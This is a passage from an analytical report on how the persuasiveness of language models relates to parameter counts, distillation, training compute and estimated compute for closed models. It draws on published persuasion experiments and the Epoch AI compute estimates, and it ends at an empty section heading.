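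Even a perfect estimate of dense-equivalent size would match models only on loss. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did about as well as denser models with the same loss on tests of language understanding and world knowledge, but worse on reading comprehension. They suggest that sparser models may do worse there because they use fewer operations per token, but say that this needs further study.

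Persuasion could depend on both knowledge and comprehension. A model that argues with facts needs stored knowledge, which may depend more on total parameters. In a conversation, it also has to understand what the other person has just written, which may depend more on active parameters. If so, total parameters could be the better measure for a 200-word message and active parameters for a conversation.

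### Training on a larger model's output

Distillation causes a different problem for a scaling plot. A developer trains a student model on the output of a usually larger teacher model, so some of the student's ability comes from the compute used to train the teacher. Neither the student's parameter count nor its own training compute accounts for this.

One method uses the teacher's output probabilities. In ordinary pre-training, the model sees a passage such as "The new tax would" and learns from the one token that came next in the original text. In distillation, the teacher reads the same passage and gives a probability for every possible next token, perhaps 40% for "raise", 25% for "hurt" and small amounts for thousands of others. The student learns to reproduce all of them by reducing

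loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

where p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Each token of text therefore teaches the student about the plausible alternatives as well as the word that actually occurred.

The other method trains the student to predict the next token in text that the teacher writes, as it would with any other text. This gives the student less information per token, but the developer needs only the teacher's answers, which a company may sell through an online service without releasing the model. The developer can also choose what the teacher writes and discard poor drafts. A student trained on a persuasive teacher's arguments might learn the teacher's style of argument along with its knowledge.

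### What the distillation scaling law predicts

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied distillation on output probabilities in students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, using up to 512 billion tokens of training text. They predict the student's loss as

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T ÷ (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A ÷ N_S^α + B ÷ D_S^β)^γ

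L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's parameter count and D_S is the number of tokens used to distill the student. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on that many tokens. The remaining letters are constants the researchers fitted to their runs. The law's predictions came within about 1% of the measured losses.

The last bracket resembles the formula for ordinary training, and it shrinks as the student gets larger or is trained on more text. A student with unlimited parameters and text would reach the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training text don't appear, because Busbridge and colleagues found that these affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

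A better teacher model improves the student model distilled from it only up to a point. Beyond that, improving the teacher makes the student worse, because the student can no longer imitate it well. This is called the capacity gap. We therefore can't tell how much a small model gained from distillation just by knowing that its teacher was very large.

Distillation beats ordinary training under two conditions. First, the student's compute or training tokens must stay below a threshold that rises with the student's size, because ordinary training does as well when given enough text. Second, the teacher must already exist or have other uses that justify training it. When Busbridge and colleagues included the teacher's training in the compute total, ordinary training always gave a lower loss for the same total. Large developers often meet the second condition because they train a large model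 to sell and can then distil smaller ones from it.

### Counting the teacher's compute

The student's position on a compute axis depends on how much of the teacher's work the researcher includes. Busbridge and colleagues divide the total into the student's training, the teacher's calculation of probabilities and the teacher's own training. With the usual approximations for dense models,

compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

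where N_T is the teacher's parameter count and D_T is the number of tokens in its training. Reading a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, which is why the middle term has a 2 where the others have a 6. If the teacher is a mixture of experts, N_T should be its active count.

The table uses a hypothetical student model with 8 billion parameters that learns from 1 trillion tokens. Its teacher has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The last row uses a different method, in which the teacher writes the training text. The developer keeps one draft in ten, so the teacher has to write 10 trillion tokens to supply the student's 1 trillion.

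| What the count includes | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with the student alone |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 4.8 × 10²² | 1 |
| Student's training and teacher's probabilities | 1.9 × 10²³ | 4 times |
| Student's training, teacher's probabilities and teacher's training | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 135 times |
| Student's training and teacher's writing, with discarded drafts | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 30 times |

The first three rows place the same model, with the same persuasive effect, at points on the axis that differ by more than a factor of 100. Someone who downloads an existing open-weight teacher has to pay only for training the student and running the teacher, so the second or fourth row is more suitable for questions about access. The third row includes all the compute behind the student, but it assigns the teacher's entire training compute to one student, even though the teacher may serve millions of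 users and train dozens of other models.

Regulators also have to choose which compute to count. EU law presumes that a model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and so places extra duties on its developer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include in that total the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, even for samples the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Developers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data or to train a teacher model used in distillation.

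The student in the last row would thus count as 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the teacher's text were private and 4.8 × 10²² if it were public, and the teacher's 6.3 × 10²⁴ would be excluded in both cases. The Commission's list of exclusions doesn't mention the calculation of output probabilities, so this seems to fall under its general rule of including all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines aren't legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* points out, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

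These rules decide which developers have extra duties, so a persuasion researcher doesn't need to adopt them. A plot could show the student's own training compute, mark distilled models with a separate symbol, and name the teacher where the developer discloses it. Many developers don't disclose the teacher, so outsiders can't tell how much of a small model's persuasiveness came from a larger one.

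### An experiment that would separate these effects

None of the main persuasion experiments has varied sparsity or distillation while holding everything else fixed. Dementaviciute and colleagues included both dense and mixture-of-experts models, but those models also differ in developer, training text, post-training and how readily they refuse tasks.

Testing sparsity would take four models with the same training text and the same chat tuning:

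- a dense model with 8 billion parameters
- a mixture of experts with 8 billion active and 32 billion total
- a mixture of experts with 8 billion active and 128 billion total
- a dense model with 32 billion parameters

The models with 8 billion active parameters would take about the same compute to train, so differences in persuasiveness among them would show the effect of total parameters. The dense 32-billion-parameter model would test the square-root rule. If the rule is right, this model should be about as persuasive as the mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion active and 128 billion total parameters, because the square root of 8 × 128 is 32.

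If persuasion follows total parameters with the slope from the single-message experiment, the 128-billion mixture of experts should beat the dense 8-billion model by 3.5 points. If it follows the square-root rule, the gap should be about 1.7 points, and if only active parameters matter, there should be no gap. If individual answers again have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need about 800 participants per model for an 80% chance of detecting the 3.5-point gap, and about 3,200 per model for the 1.7-point gap. Hackenburg and colleagues have recruited far more people than that, so the main obstacle is the cost of training the models.

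To test distillation, researchers could train three 8-billion-parameter students of the same design on 1 trillion tokens each: one on ordinary text, one on a teacher's probabilities for that text, and one on text the teacher wrote. The students would have the same size and training compute, excluding the teacher's compute, so any difference in persuasive effect would come from the teacher or its text. The chat-tuning examples would have to come from a source other than the teacher, or the teacher would influence all three students. A fourth student could train on more ordinary text, using extra compute equal to what the teacher used to produce the second student's probabilities. With the 70-billion-parameter teacher from the earlier example, that would be enough for about 2.9 trillion extra tokens. Comparing the second and fourth students would show whether running a teacher increases persuasion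 more than using the same compute to train the student for longer.

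## Training compute

Training compute combines a model's parameter count and the amount of text it was trained on into one number. Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B have similar parameter counts, but their training compute differs by a factor of 4.3. Hackenburg and colleagues measured model scale by training compute in their conversation experiments.

### Where the factor of 6 comes from

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

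1. The model first predicts the next token. It multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total, which makes 2 operations per parameter.
2. The training program then works backwards from the prediction error. It calculates how the error would change if the parameter were slightly larger, so that it knows which way to adjust it. This takes another multiplication and another addition.
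3. The program also calculates how the error would change if the parameter's input were slightly larger. That input came from the layer before, and the program needs the result to adjust the parameters there. This takes one more multiplication and one more addition.

Step 1 multiplies an input x by a parameter w to give the output w × x. If g is the change in the error per unit change in that output, step 2 calculates g × x and step 3 calculates g × w. Running a trained model requires only step 1, so it takes 2 operations per parameter per token.

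For Llama3-8B, with 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

which is the figure that Hackenburg and colleagues list. The formula ignores some smaller costs. Attention also compares tokens with one another, for example, which involves no parameters and costs more in longer passages. But an error of 10% moves a model by only 0.04 of a tenfold step, and at the slopes found in these experiments that is worth less than a tenth of a percentage point.

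In the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, every open-weight model in the table fits the formula except Qwen1.5-110B-chat. It is listed with 110 billion parameters, 4 trillion training tokens and 1.98 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Those parameters and tokens imply 2.64 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the listed figure would be correct for 3 trillion tokens, so either the token count or the compute is wrong. The accepted manuscript of the *Science* paper repeats the entry. The error hardly affects the results, because it moves one model by an eighth of an order of magnitude, or about 0.2 points at the study's overall slope.

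### How the conversation experiments measured scale

*Science* published the experiments in December 2025. The researchers ran three studies of UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025, with 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants. The total of 76,977 counts some people more than once, and 42,357 different people took part.

Most of the evidence about scale comes from Study 1, which tested 13 models on ten political issues. In this study, 75% of participants discussed one of the issues with an AI, 5% read a message written by GPT-4o, and 20% formed the control group. Most of the control group also chatted with an AI, but about something unrelated to politics, so talking to a chatbot can't by itself explain the difference between the groups.

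The researchers sorted the models into five groups by compute, then randomly assigned each participant in a political conversation to a group and then to a model within it. Llama3-405B was the only model in its group, so its estimated persuasive effect has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, compared with 1.3 for Qwen1.5-0.5B, which shared the smallest group's participants with two other models. Each conversation also used one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random. A model's estimated effect is therefore an average over the strategies, so it can't be higher than another model's just because the model received better instructions.

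Hackenburg and colleagues chat-tuned ten of the models by training the pre-trained versions on the same 100,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, after removing refusals and references to being an AI. The other three, GPT-4o and two of Alibaba's own chat models, were post-trained by their developers. Study 2 tested two of the chat-tuned models again and added GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5. Study 3 tested GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o. Both later studies used 697 issues.

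The analysis had two main steps. The researchers first estimated each model's persuasive effect within each study, leaving out the versions they had trained specifically to persuade. That gave 22 estimates for 17 models. They then fitted a line through the estimates with a Bayesian meta-regression:

persuasive effect = study baseline + slope × log₁₀(compute ÷ 10²¹)

A meta-regression gives precise estimates more weight than noisy ones. Each study has its own baseline (a study fixed effect), so the slope comes from comparing models within a study. Without separate baselines, an easier set of issues in Study 3 could make its large models look more persuasive than they are. The Bayesian intervals contain the slope with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions.

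| Models | Number of models | Estimates | Compute (FLOP) | Slope per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 22 | 7.2 × 10²¹ to 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Chat-tuned | 10 | 12 | 7.2 × 10²¹ to 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developer post-trained | 7 | 10 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ to 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The overall slope of 1.59 points means that doubling the compute adds about half a point. The slope isn't sensitive to dropout. When the researchers assumed that participants who dropped out after being assigned to a group hadn't changed their minds, the three slopes were 1.58, 1.83 and 0.29. Weighting the participants to match the UK census made no substantive difference either.

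### Chat-tuned models

The slope for chat-tuned models is the best available evidence on what pre-training compute does to persuasion, because these models all had the same post-training. For Study 1, the fitted line is

persuasive effect = 0.43 + 1.83 × log₁₀(compute ÷ 10²¹)

It predicts 5.7 points for Llama3-8B, which scored 5.2, and 8.8 for Llama3-405B, which scored 8.7.

The straight-line fit is less certain for the chat-tuned models than for all the models together. For the chat-tuned models, a flexible curve predicted left-out results better than the line by 1.9 standard errors. Hackenburg and colleagues kept the line because this advantage fell just short of statistical significance. The Study 1 estimates suggest that the slope gets shallower as compute increases. An unweighted line through the five chat-tuned models with the least compute rises by about 2.7 points per tenfold increase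 in compute, while a line through the other five rises by about 1.5. This is weak evidence because each line is fitted to only five noisy points, but the gain for larger models will probably be less than 1.83 points per tenfold increase.

A compute axis also doesn't show how a developer divided compute between parameters and training text. Qwen1.5-32B and Llama3-8B took almost the same compute, at 7.7 and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, but Qwen1.5-32B has four times the parameters and Llama3-8B was trained on nearly four times the text. In Study 1, Qwen1.5-32B scored 7.4 points and Llama3-8B scored 5.2, a gap of 2.1 before rounding, with a margin of error of about 1.5.

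The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts a gap in this direction. With the same round values as before, the part of the loss that training can remove is 22% lower for the Qwen model. This is only one pair picked out of many, and Llama3-8B did somewhat better in Study 2, at 5.9 points. Still, the two models are at nearly the same point on a compute axis, and they probably aren't equally persuasive.

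### Developer post-trained models

The slope for developer post-trained models is much shallower, at 0.32 points, and much less certain. To test the difference, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted both groups together, with a separate slope for each. The developer slope was lower by 1.39 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72 that narrowly excludes zero. This difference is smaller than the 1.51-point gap between the separately fitted slopes (1.83 and 0.32) because the joint fit gives the two groups the same study baselines.

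Two models in Study 1 help explain why the slopes differ. The researchers tested Qwen1.5-72B with their own chat tuning and in Alibaba's released chat version. Both versions started from the same pre-trained model, so they have the same position on the compute axis. The researchers' version scored 6.3 points and Alibaba's scored 8.7. The 2.4-point gap (margin of error about 1.6) is larger than the gain the chat-tuned line predicts from a tenfold increase in compute.

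In the joint fit, developers' own post-training adds a little over 2 points at 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1 point at 10²⁵. If post-training helps weaker models most, it would flatten the slope across developers' models even though more pre-training still helped each one. But the pattern could also arise by chance, because the few developers in the sample happened to post-train their models differently. Seven models are too few to tell which explanation is right, especially since the compute figures for five of them are outside estimates.

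The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the same data and claims that persuasiveness increases with scale, both for the open models with constant post-training and for the closed models. Both fitted lines slope upwards, but the evidence for the closed models is too weak to support the claim. Their estimated slope is 0.32 with a standard error of 0.76, which leaves roughly a one-in-three chance that the true slope is zero or negative.

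Scale may still matter for these models, since the interval extends to 1.85, just above the estimate for chat-tuned models. In its separate account of the experiments, AISI claims only that larger models were more persuasive when post-training was held constant.

The slope of 1.83 is the best estimate of how more pre-training affects persuasiveness when post-training is fixed. The slope of 0.32 describes how persuasiveness varies with compute among models as companies release them, but it is too uncertain to use for forecasting. The overall slope of 1.59 mixes the two, and its main advantage is that the researchers preregistered that analysis.

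### Two meanings of effective compute

Hackenburg and colleagues label their axis "effective pre-training compute", which they define as the total FLOP used to pre-train a model. Forecasters usually use "effective compute" for an adjusted figure:

effective compute = training compute × improvement in algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods that reach a given loss with a quarter of the compute needed two years ago. By the forecasters' definition, the model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP relative to the older methods, but the persuasion study would plot it at 10²⁵ FLOP.

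Confusing training compute with effective compute can distort a forecast. If effective compute grows tenfold because developers use four times as much training compute and methods that are 2.5 times as efficient, the study's overall slope predicts a gain of about 1.0 point from the extra training compute. Applying the slope to the full tenfold increase would give 1.6 points. The extra 0.6 points depend on the assumption that a more efficient algorithm adds as much persuasiveness as the compute it replaces, which the study didn't test.

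The assumption is plausible if persuasiveness depends mainly on pre-training loss, since better algorithms and more compute both lower it. But developers released all ten chat-tuned models within about six months in 2024, so their slope contains little information about progress in algorithms.

### The computation that this axis omits

Pre-training compute excludes any computation done on a model afterwards, but for ordinary chat tuning that amount is tiny. The researchers' 100,000 conversations had at most 2,106 tokens each, or at most about 211 million in total. That is 0.0014% of Llama3-405B's training text, so including the tuning compute wouldn't visibly move the model on the plot.

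Different post-training changed Qwen1.5-72B's result by about 2.4 points. Adding post-training FLOP to the compute total wouldn't fix the axis, because the effect depends on which examples a developer chooses and which answers it rewards.

Reinforcement learning can use much more compute, because the model has to write the text it learns from. It makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6 more. If a model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens then made a billion attempts of 5,000 tokens each, that would add 44% to its training compute.

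A 44% increase in training compute is only about a sixth of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so the chat-tuned line predicts a gain of 0.3 points. The actual effect on persuasion could be far larger, or negative, depending on whether the scoring used in training rewards convincing arguments, cautious ones or something unrelated, such as correct code.

The axis also omits computation at the time of use. Some models write out long reasoning before they answer. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token reply uses about 26 times as much computation as it would for the reply alone, but its pre-training compute stays the same. Writing several replies and sending the best one, which the researchers tried in Study 2, also uses more computation.

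### Training models to persuade

Study 2 tested two kinds of persuasion-specific post-training on chat-tuned versions of Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.1-405B. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good examples. The researchers started with the conversations from Study 1, excluding those with its weaker models. They predicted each participant's final attitude from their initial attitude, the issue and personal details such as age and education. They then kept the quarter of conversations in which participants' attitudes had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained the models on 9,270 of them.

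The second method used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuaded the participant would be at the end. At each turn of a chat, the Llama model wrote 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

The table gives the persuasive effect of each version in percentage points.

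| Post-training | Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat tuning only | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| With fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| With the reward model | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| With both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The reward model added an average of 2.3 points across the two models (interval 1.9 to 2.8). Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations added 0.3 points, which wasn't significantly different from zero. Imitating successful conversations may help little because participants change their minds for many reasons besides the AI's choice of words, so many of the selected conversations could have succeeded by luck.

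The reward model made the 8-billion-parameter model 3.0 points more persuasive, which matches the gain the chat-tuned line predicts from about 46 times as much pre-training compute. Llama3.1-405B took 51 times as much compute to pre-train as the 8-billion-parameter model, but without the reward model it was 1.3 points less persuasive than the smaller model with it.

These comparisons leave out the compute used for the reward model. With GPT-4o included, pre-training the two models took about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. The chat-tuned line predicts 8.4 points at that level, close to the 9.0 that the pair achieved. The small model looks exceptional only if the plot leaves out the large model's compute, as with a distilled model and its teacher.

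However, the smaller count is often the relevant one for questions about access. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's commercial service without having to pre-train it, and someone else might similarly fine-tune an open-weight model.

The reward model helped developers' own models much less, by 0.6 points on average across Studies 2 and 3. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves a reward model less to choose between. They also think their method understates what a reward model can do, because all the candidate replies in a conversation followed the same randomly assigned strategy. The reward model could never choose, say, a factual argument over a story.

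### Converting the single-message slope

The single-message experiment found a slope of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Converting this to compute requires an assumption about the amount of training text. The slope is still 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute if the amount of text stays fixed, but it halves to 1.45 if the text grows in proportion to the parameters.

More generally, if D grows as N^k, the slope per tenfold increase in compute is 2.9 ÷ (1 + k). Alibaba trained Qwen1.5-72B on 1.25 times as much text as Qwen1.5-0.5B, so k is about 0.04 between those two models and the converted slope is about 2.8. Across model families, k depends on which models a researcher includes. For GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, a conversion would require guessing the amount of training text as well as using the assumed parameter count.

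Neither 2.9 nor 1.45 is directly comparable with the 1.59 points from the conversation experiments, because the experiments differed in country, issues and format. The single-message sample also included much smaller models, which may improve steeply as they learn to complete the task at all, a gain that larger models can't repeat. The 1.59 also includes more developer post-trained models, which lower it. The chat-tuned slope of 1.83 is a closer counterpart, but the tuning data still differed.

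The choice of conversion can reverse the conclusion. In the conversation paper, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversations could benefit more from scale than single messages do. A single-message slope of 1.45 points fits that idea because it is slightly below the conversation slopes of 1.59 and 1.83, but a slope of 2.9 contradicts it because it is well above both.

A better test would compare the two formats for the same models in the same experiment. The conversation studies did this for only two models. GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Conversation's advantage was 3.6 points for GPT-4.5, which probably took several times as much compute to train. The 0.7-point difference is well within the margin of error, and the two comparisons come from different studies that covered different issues.

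## Models whose training compute is undisclosed

OpenAI and xAI haven't published the training compute of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Grok-3. Eight of the ten estimates behind the slope for developer post-trained models come from these models, so Hackenburg and colleagues had to rely on outsiders' compute figures for most of those points. The slope for chat-tuned models avoids this problem because Alibaba and Meta disclosed the models' parameter and token counts.

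### How outsiders estimate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, describes three methods. When a developer discloses the parameter and token counts, Epoch AI applies the 6 × N × D formula. It prefers this method wherever it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about how efficiently the chips ran:

compute = chips × training time in seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

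Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. For example, OpenAI disclosed that its ImageGPT model took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which can perform 125 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that chip time by the peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

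If a developer discloses neither set of details, Epoch AI can work backwards from benchmark results:

1. It collects benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates the score to the logarithm of compute.
3. It finds the compute at which each curve reaches the undisclosed model's score.
4. It takes the median of these values across the benchmarks.

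Suppose the curve for one benchmark is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(log₁₀(compute) − 24))

A model that scores 73% then gets an estimated training compute of 10²⁵ FLOP. The method is less reliable where the curve flattens near the top. Two extra percentage points raise the estimate by about a fifth for a model scoring 50%, but more than triple it for a model scoring 95%.

Epoch AI checked the benchmark method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama3-405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against a true figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method overestimates compute for developers whose models score higher than the reference models at the same compute.

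The database also gives each entry a confidence label with a stated 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. A "Speculative" interval therefore covers a nearly 1,000-fold range, almost as wide as the gap between Qwen1.5-7B and GPT-4.5 on the persuasion study's compute axis.

### Where the persuasion study's figures came from

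The caption of the study's main plot cites Epoch AI as the source of the figures for all four models, but a note to the table of models gives a different source for GPT-4.5.

| Model | Compute used (FLOP) | Basis | Other evidence (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI estimate, method not given in the study | None |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Ten times the estimate for GPT-4 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ from Epoch AI; 0.9 to 7 × 10²⁶ from hardware |
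| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, training time and xAI's statements | 3 × 10²⁶, from a remark by Elon Musk |

**GPT-3.5.** The study also lists a parameter count of about 20 billion. With the compute figure, that would imply about 21 trillion training tokens for a dense model. Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024, so OpenAI is unlikely to have used more for a model it released over two years before GPT-4.5. At least one of the figures is probably wrong, or they describe different versions of the model.

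**GPT-4o.** Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute from benchmark scores, so its position on the compute axis is partly a measure of capability. The estimate is nearly the same as the known compute of Llama3-405B, which means roughly that GPT-4o's benchmark results resemble those of a model trained with that much compute. If OpenAI achieved those results with better algorithms or post-training, the true figure is lower. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI instead uses a range of 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (10th to 90th percentile).

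Estimating compute from benchmark scores affects the persuasion plot because GPT-4o supplies four of the ten developer estimates. Suppose a developer improves a model's post-training, and both its benchmark scores and its persuasiveness rise. The model's point should move straight up, because its pre-training compute hasn't changed. If compute is estimated from benchmark scores, the point also moves right, so some of the effect of post-training looks like an effect of scale. Epoch AI recommends leaving such estimates out of any analysis of how benchmark scores depend on compute. The same caution applies to persuasion if persuasive models also tend to do well on benchmarks.

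Hackenburg and colleagues estimated GPT-4.5's training compute by multiplying Epoch AI's GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by ten. They based the multiplier on remarks by industry insiders, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, that GPT-4.5 took about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4. The GPT-4 estimate rests on second-hand reports about OpenAI's hardware and training time, and Epoch AI's documentation uses it as an example of the "Speculative" category. The GPT-4.5 figure therefore depends on two uncertain numbers, the GPT-4 estimate and the multiplier.

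Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the persuasion study's figure. This also appears to be a benchmark-based estimate. But Epoch AI says in the spending analysis that it has better evidence about GPT-4.5's hardware, which it estimates at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. At 30% to 50% utilisation, the lowest assumptions give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the highest give 7 × 10²⁶. The middle is around 2.7 × 10²⁶, so the hardware evidence supports the persuasion study's figure more than the lower one.

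**Grok-3.** Epoch AI labels this estimate "high-precision" because xAI and its founder, Elon Musk, made public statements about the hardware and training. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* quotes Musk's claim that pre-training took ten times as much compute as Grok-2's. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-2 is 3.0 × 10²⁵, so Musk's claim implies 3 × 10²⁶, about a third less than the figure in the study. Epoch AI described xAI's public statements as often vague when it estimated the resources behind the later Grok-4, and the statements about Grok-3 may be vague too.

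### How errors in compute flatten a slope

Suppose two models each took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and have a persuasive effect of 6 points, and two others each took 10²⁶ FLOP and have an effect of 10 points. The true slope is 2 points per tenfold increase in compute. If one compute estimate in each pair is ten times too low and the other is ten times too high, the 6-point models appear at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 10-point models at 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. A line fitted to these estimates has a slope of only 1, because the errors spread the models out horizontally without changing their persuasive effects.

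In general, if the errors are random,

expected slope = true slope × V(true) ÷ (V(true) + V(error))

where V(true) is the variance of the true values of log₁₀(compute) and V(error) is the variance of the errors on the same scale. In the example both variances are 1, so the slope halves. Testing more participants wouldn't fix this, because it would only make the vertical positions more precise.

If every training-compute estimate is three times too high, all the points move the same distance to the right on a logarithmic axis and the slope stays the same. But if the overestimates grow with model size, the points spread out and the slope falls. If the errors affect only closed models, those models move relative to the open-weight ones, which changes the slope for all models together.

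The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to true compute and to persuasiveness. Benchmark-based estimates may violate this assumption. If unusually good post-training raises both a model's estimated compute and its persuasiveness, the error can make the slope steeper instead of shallower. The true developer slope therefore isn't necessarily higher than the published one.

### Could these errors explain the slope of 0.32?

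The developer slope is 0.32 and the chat-tuned slope is 1.83. Differences in post-training may explain the gap. Alternatively, the true slope may be 1.83 for both groups, and errors in the compute figures may have lowered the developer estimate.

Errors in the compute estimates would need a standard deviation of 0.69 on the log₁₀ scale, a factor of 4.9, to reduce the slope from 1.83 to 0.32. This calculation uses the ten developer estimates and compares each model's log₁₀(compute) with the average in its own study, because the published fit gives each study its own baseline. The variance of these differences is 0.58. (The squared differences add up to 4.03, divided by 7 because the calculation uses ten estimates and three study averages.) For the slope to fall that far, true differences in compute could account for only 0.32 ÷ 1.83, or 17%, of the variance. Errors would have to account for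 the remaining 0.48, which has a square root of 0.69.

This calculation treats all ten positions as independent guesses, but Alibaba disclosed the size and training data of its two chat models, and an error in GPT-4o's figure affects every study in the same direction. If only the four undisclosed figures had errors, and each figure's error were the same in every study, the errors would need a standard deviation of a factor of 6.3.

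Epoch AI's check of the benchmark method suggests smaller errors, averaging a factor of 2.2. If the errors are normally distributed on a log scale, their standard deviation is a factor of 2.7. Errors of that size in the four figures would reduce a slope of 1.83 to about 1.4. If all four figures had the uncertainty of the "Likely" category, with a standard deviation of about a factor of 4, the expected slope would be about 1.0. Random errors could account for roughly 30% to 60% of the gap between 1.83 and 0.32.

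If errors in the compute estimates explained the whole gap, the models' true compute would typically be within a factor of about 2 of their study's average. But the estimates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5, which appeared in the same study, differ by a factor of 81.

Another way to test the explanation is to change the compute figures and refit the line. The table uses an unweighted least-squares fit with a separate baseline for each study. With the original figures, this fit gives a slope of 0.52. The published slope is 0.32 because that analysis gives more weight to precise estimates and limits the influence of outliers.

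| Compute figure changed | Slope per tenfold compute |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 at 2.4 × 10²³ (20 billion parameters and an assumed 2 trillion tokens) | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o at either 10²⁵ or 5 × 10²⁵ | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI's list) | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.5 at 7 × 10²⁶ (top of the hardware range) | 0.60 |
| Grok-3 at 3 × 10²⁶ (Musk's remark) | 0.60 |
| Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁵ (a tenth of the estimate) | 0.86 |

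None of these changes brings the slope close to 1.83, and replacing the GPT-4.5 figure with Epoch AI's makes it shallower. Even if Grok-3 was trained with only a tenth of its estimated compute, the slope would be less than half that of the chat-tuned models.

Post-training affects the fit by a similar amount. In Study 3, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.2 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Leaving out the March version raises the slope from 0.52 to 0.85, about as much as cutting Grok-3's compute to a tenth. The study uses the same compute figure for both versions, but Epoch AI's spending analysis allows for extra training of up to 100% of the original compute for OpenAI's updates of GPT-4o. If the March version took twice as much compute, a slope of 1.83 would predict a gain of only 0.6 points, so most of the difference must have another cause.

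Grok-3's result is also hard to explain by errors in the compute estimates. It was 2.7 points less persuasive than the March version of GPT-4o, although its estimated compute is 12 times as high. For both models to lie on a line with a slope of 1.83, the ratio between their compute estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 350.

Post-training is therefore very likely part of the reason for the shallow slope, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the only reason. Plausible errors in the compute estimates could also flatten the slope considerably, as could chance with so few models. Removing both versions of GPT-4o raises the unweighted slope to 1.3, but nearly all of that slope comes from the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5. A slope that depends this heavily on one model can't show how much scale matters at the frontier.

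### What developers disclose now

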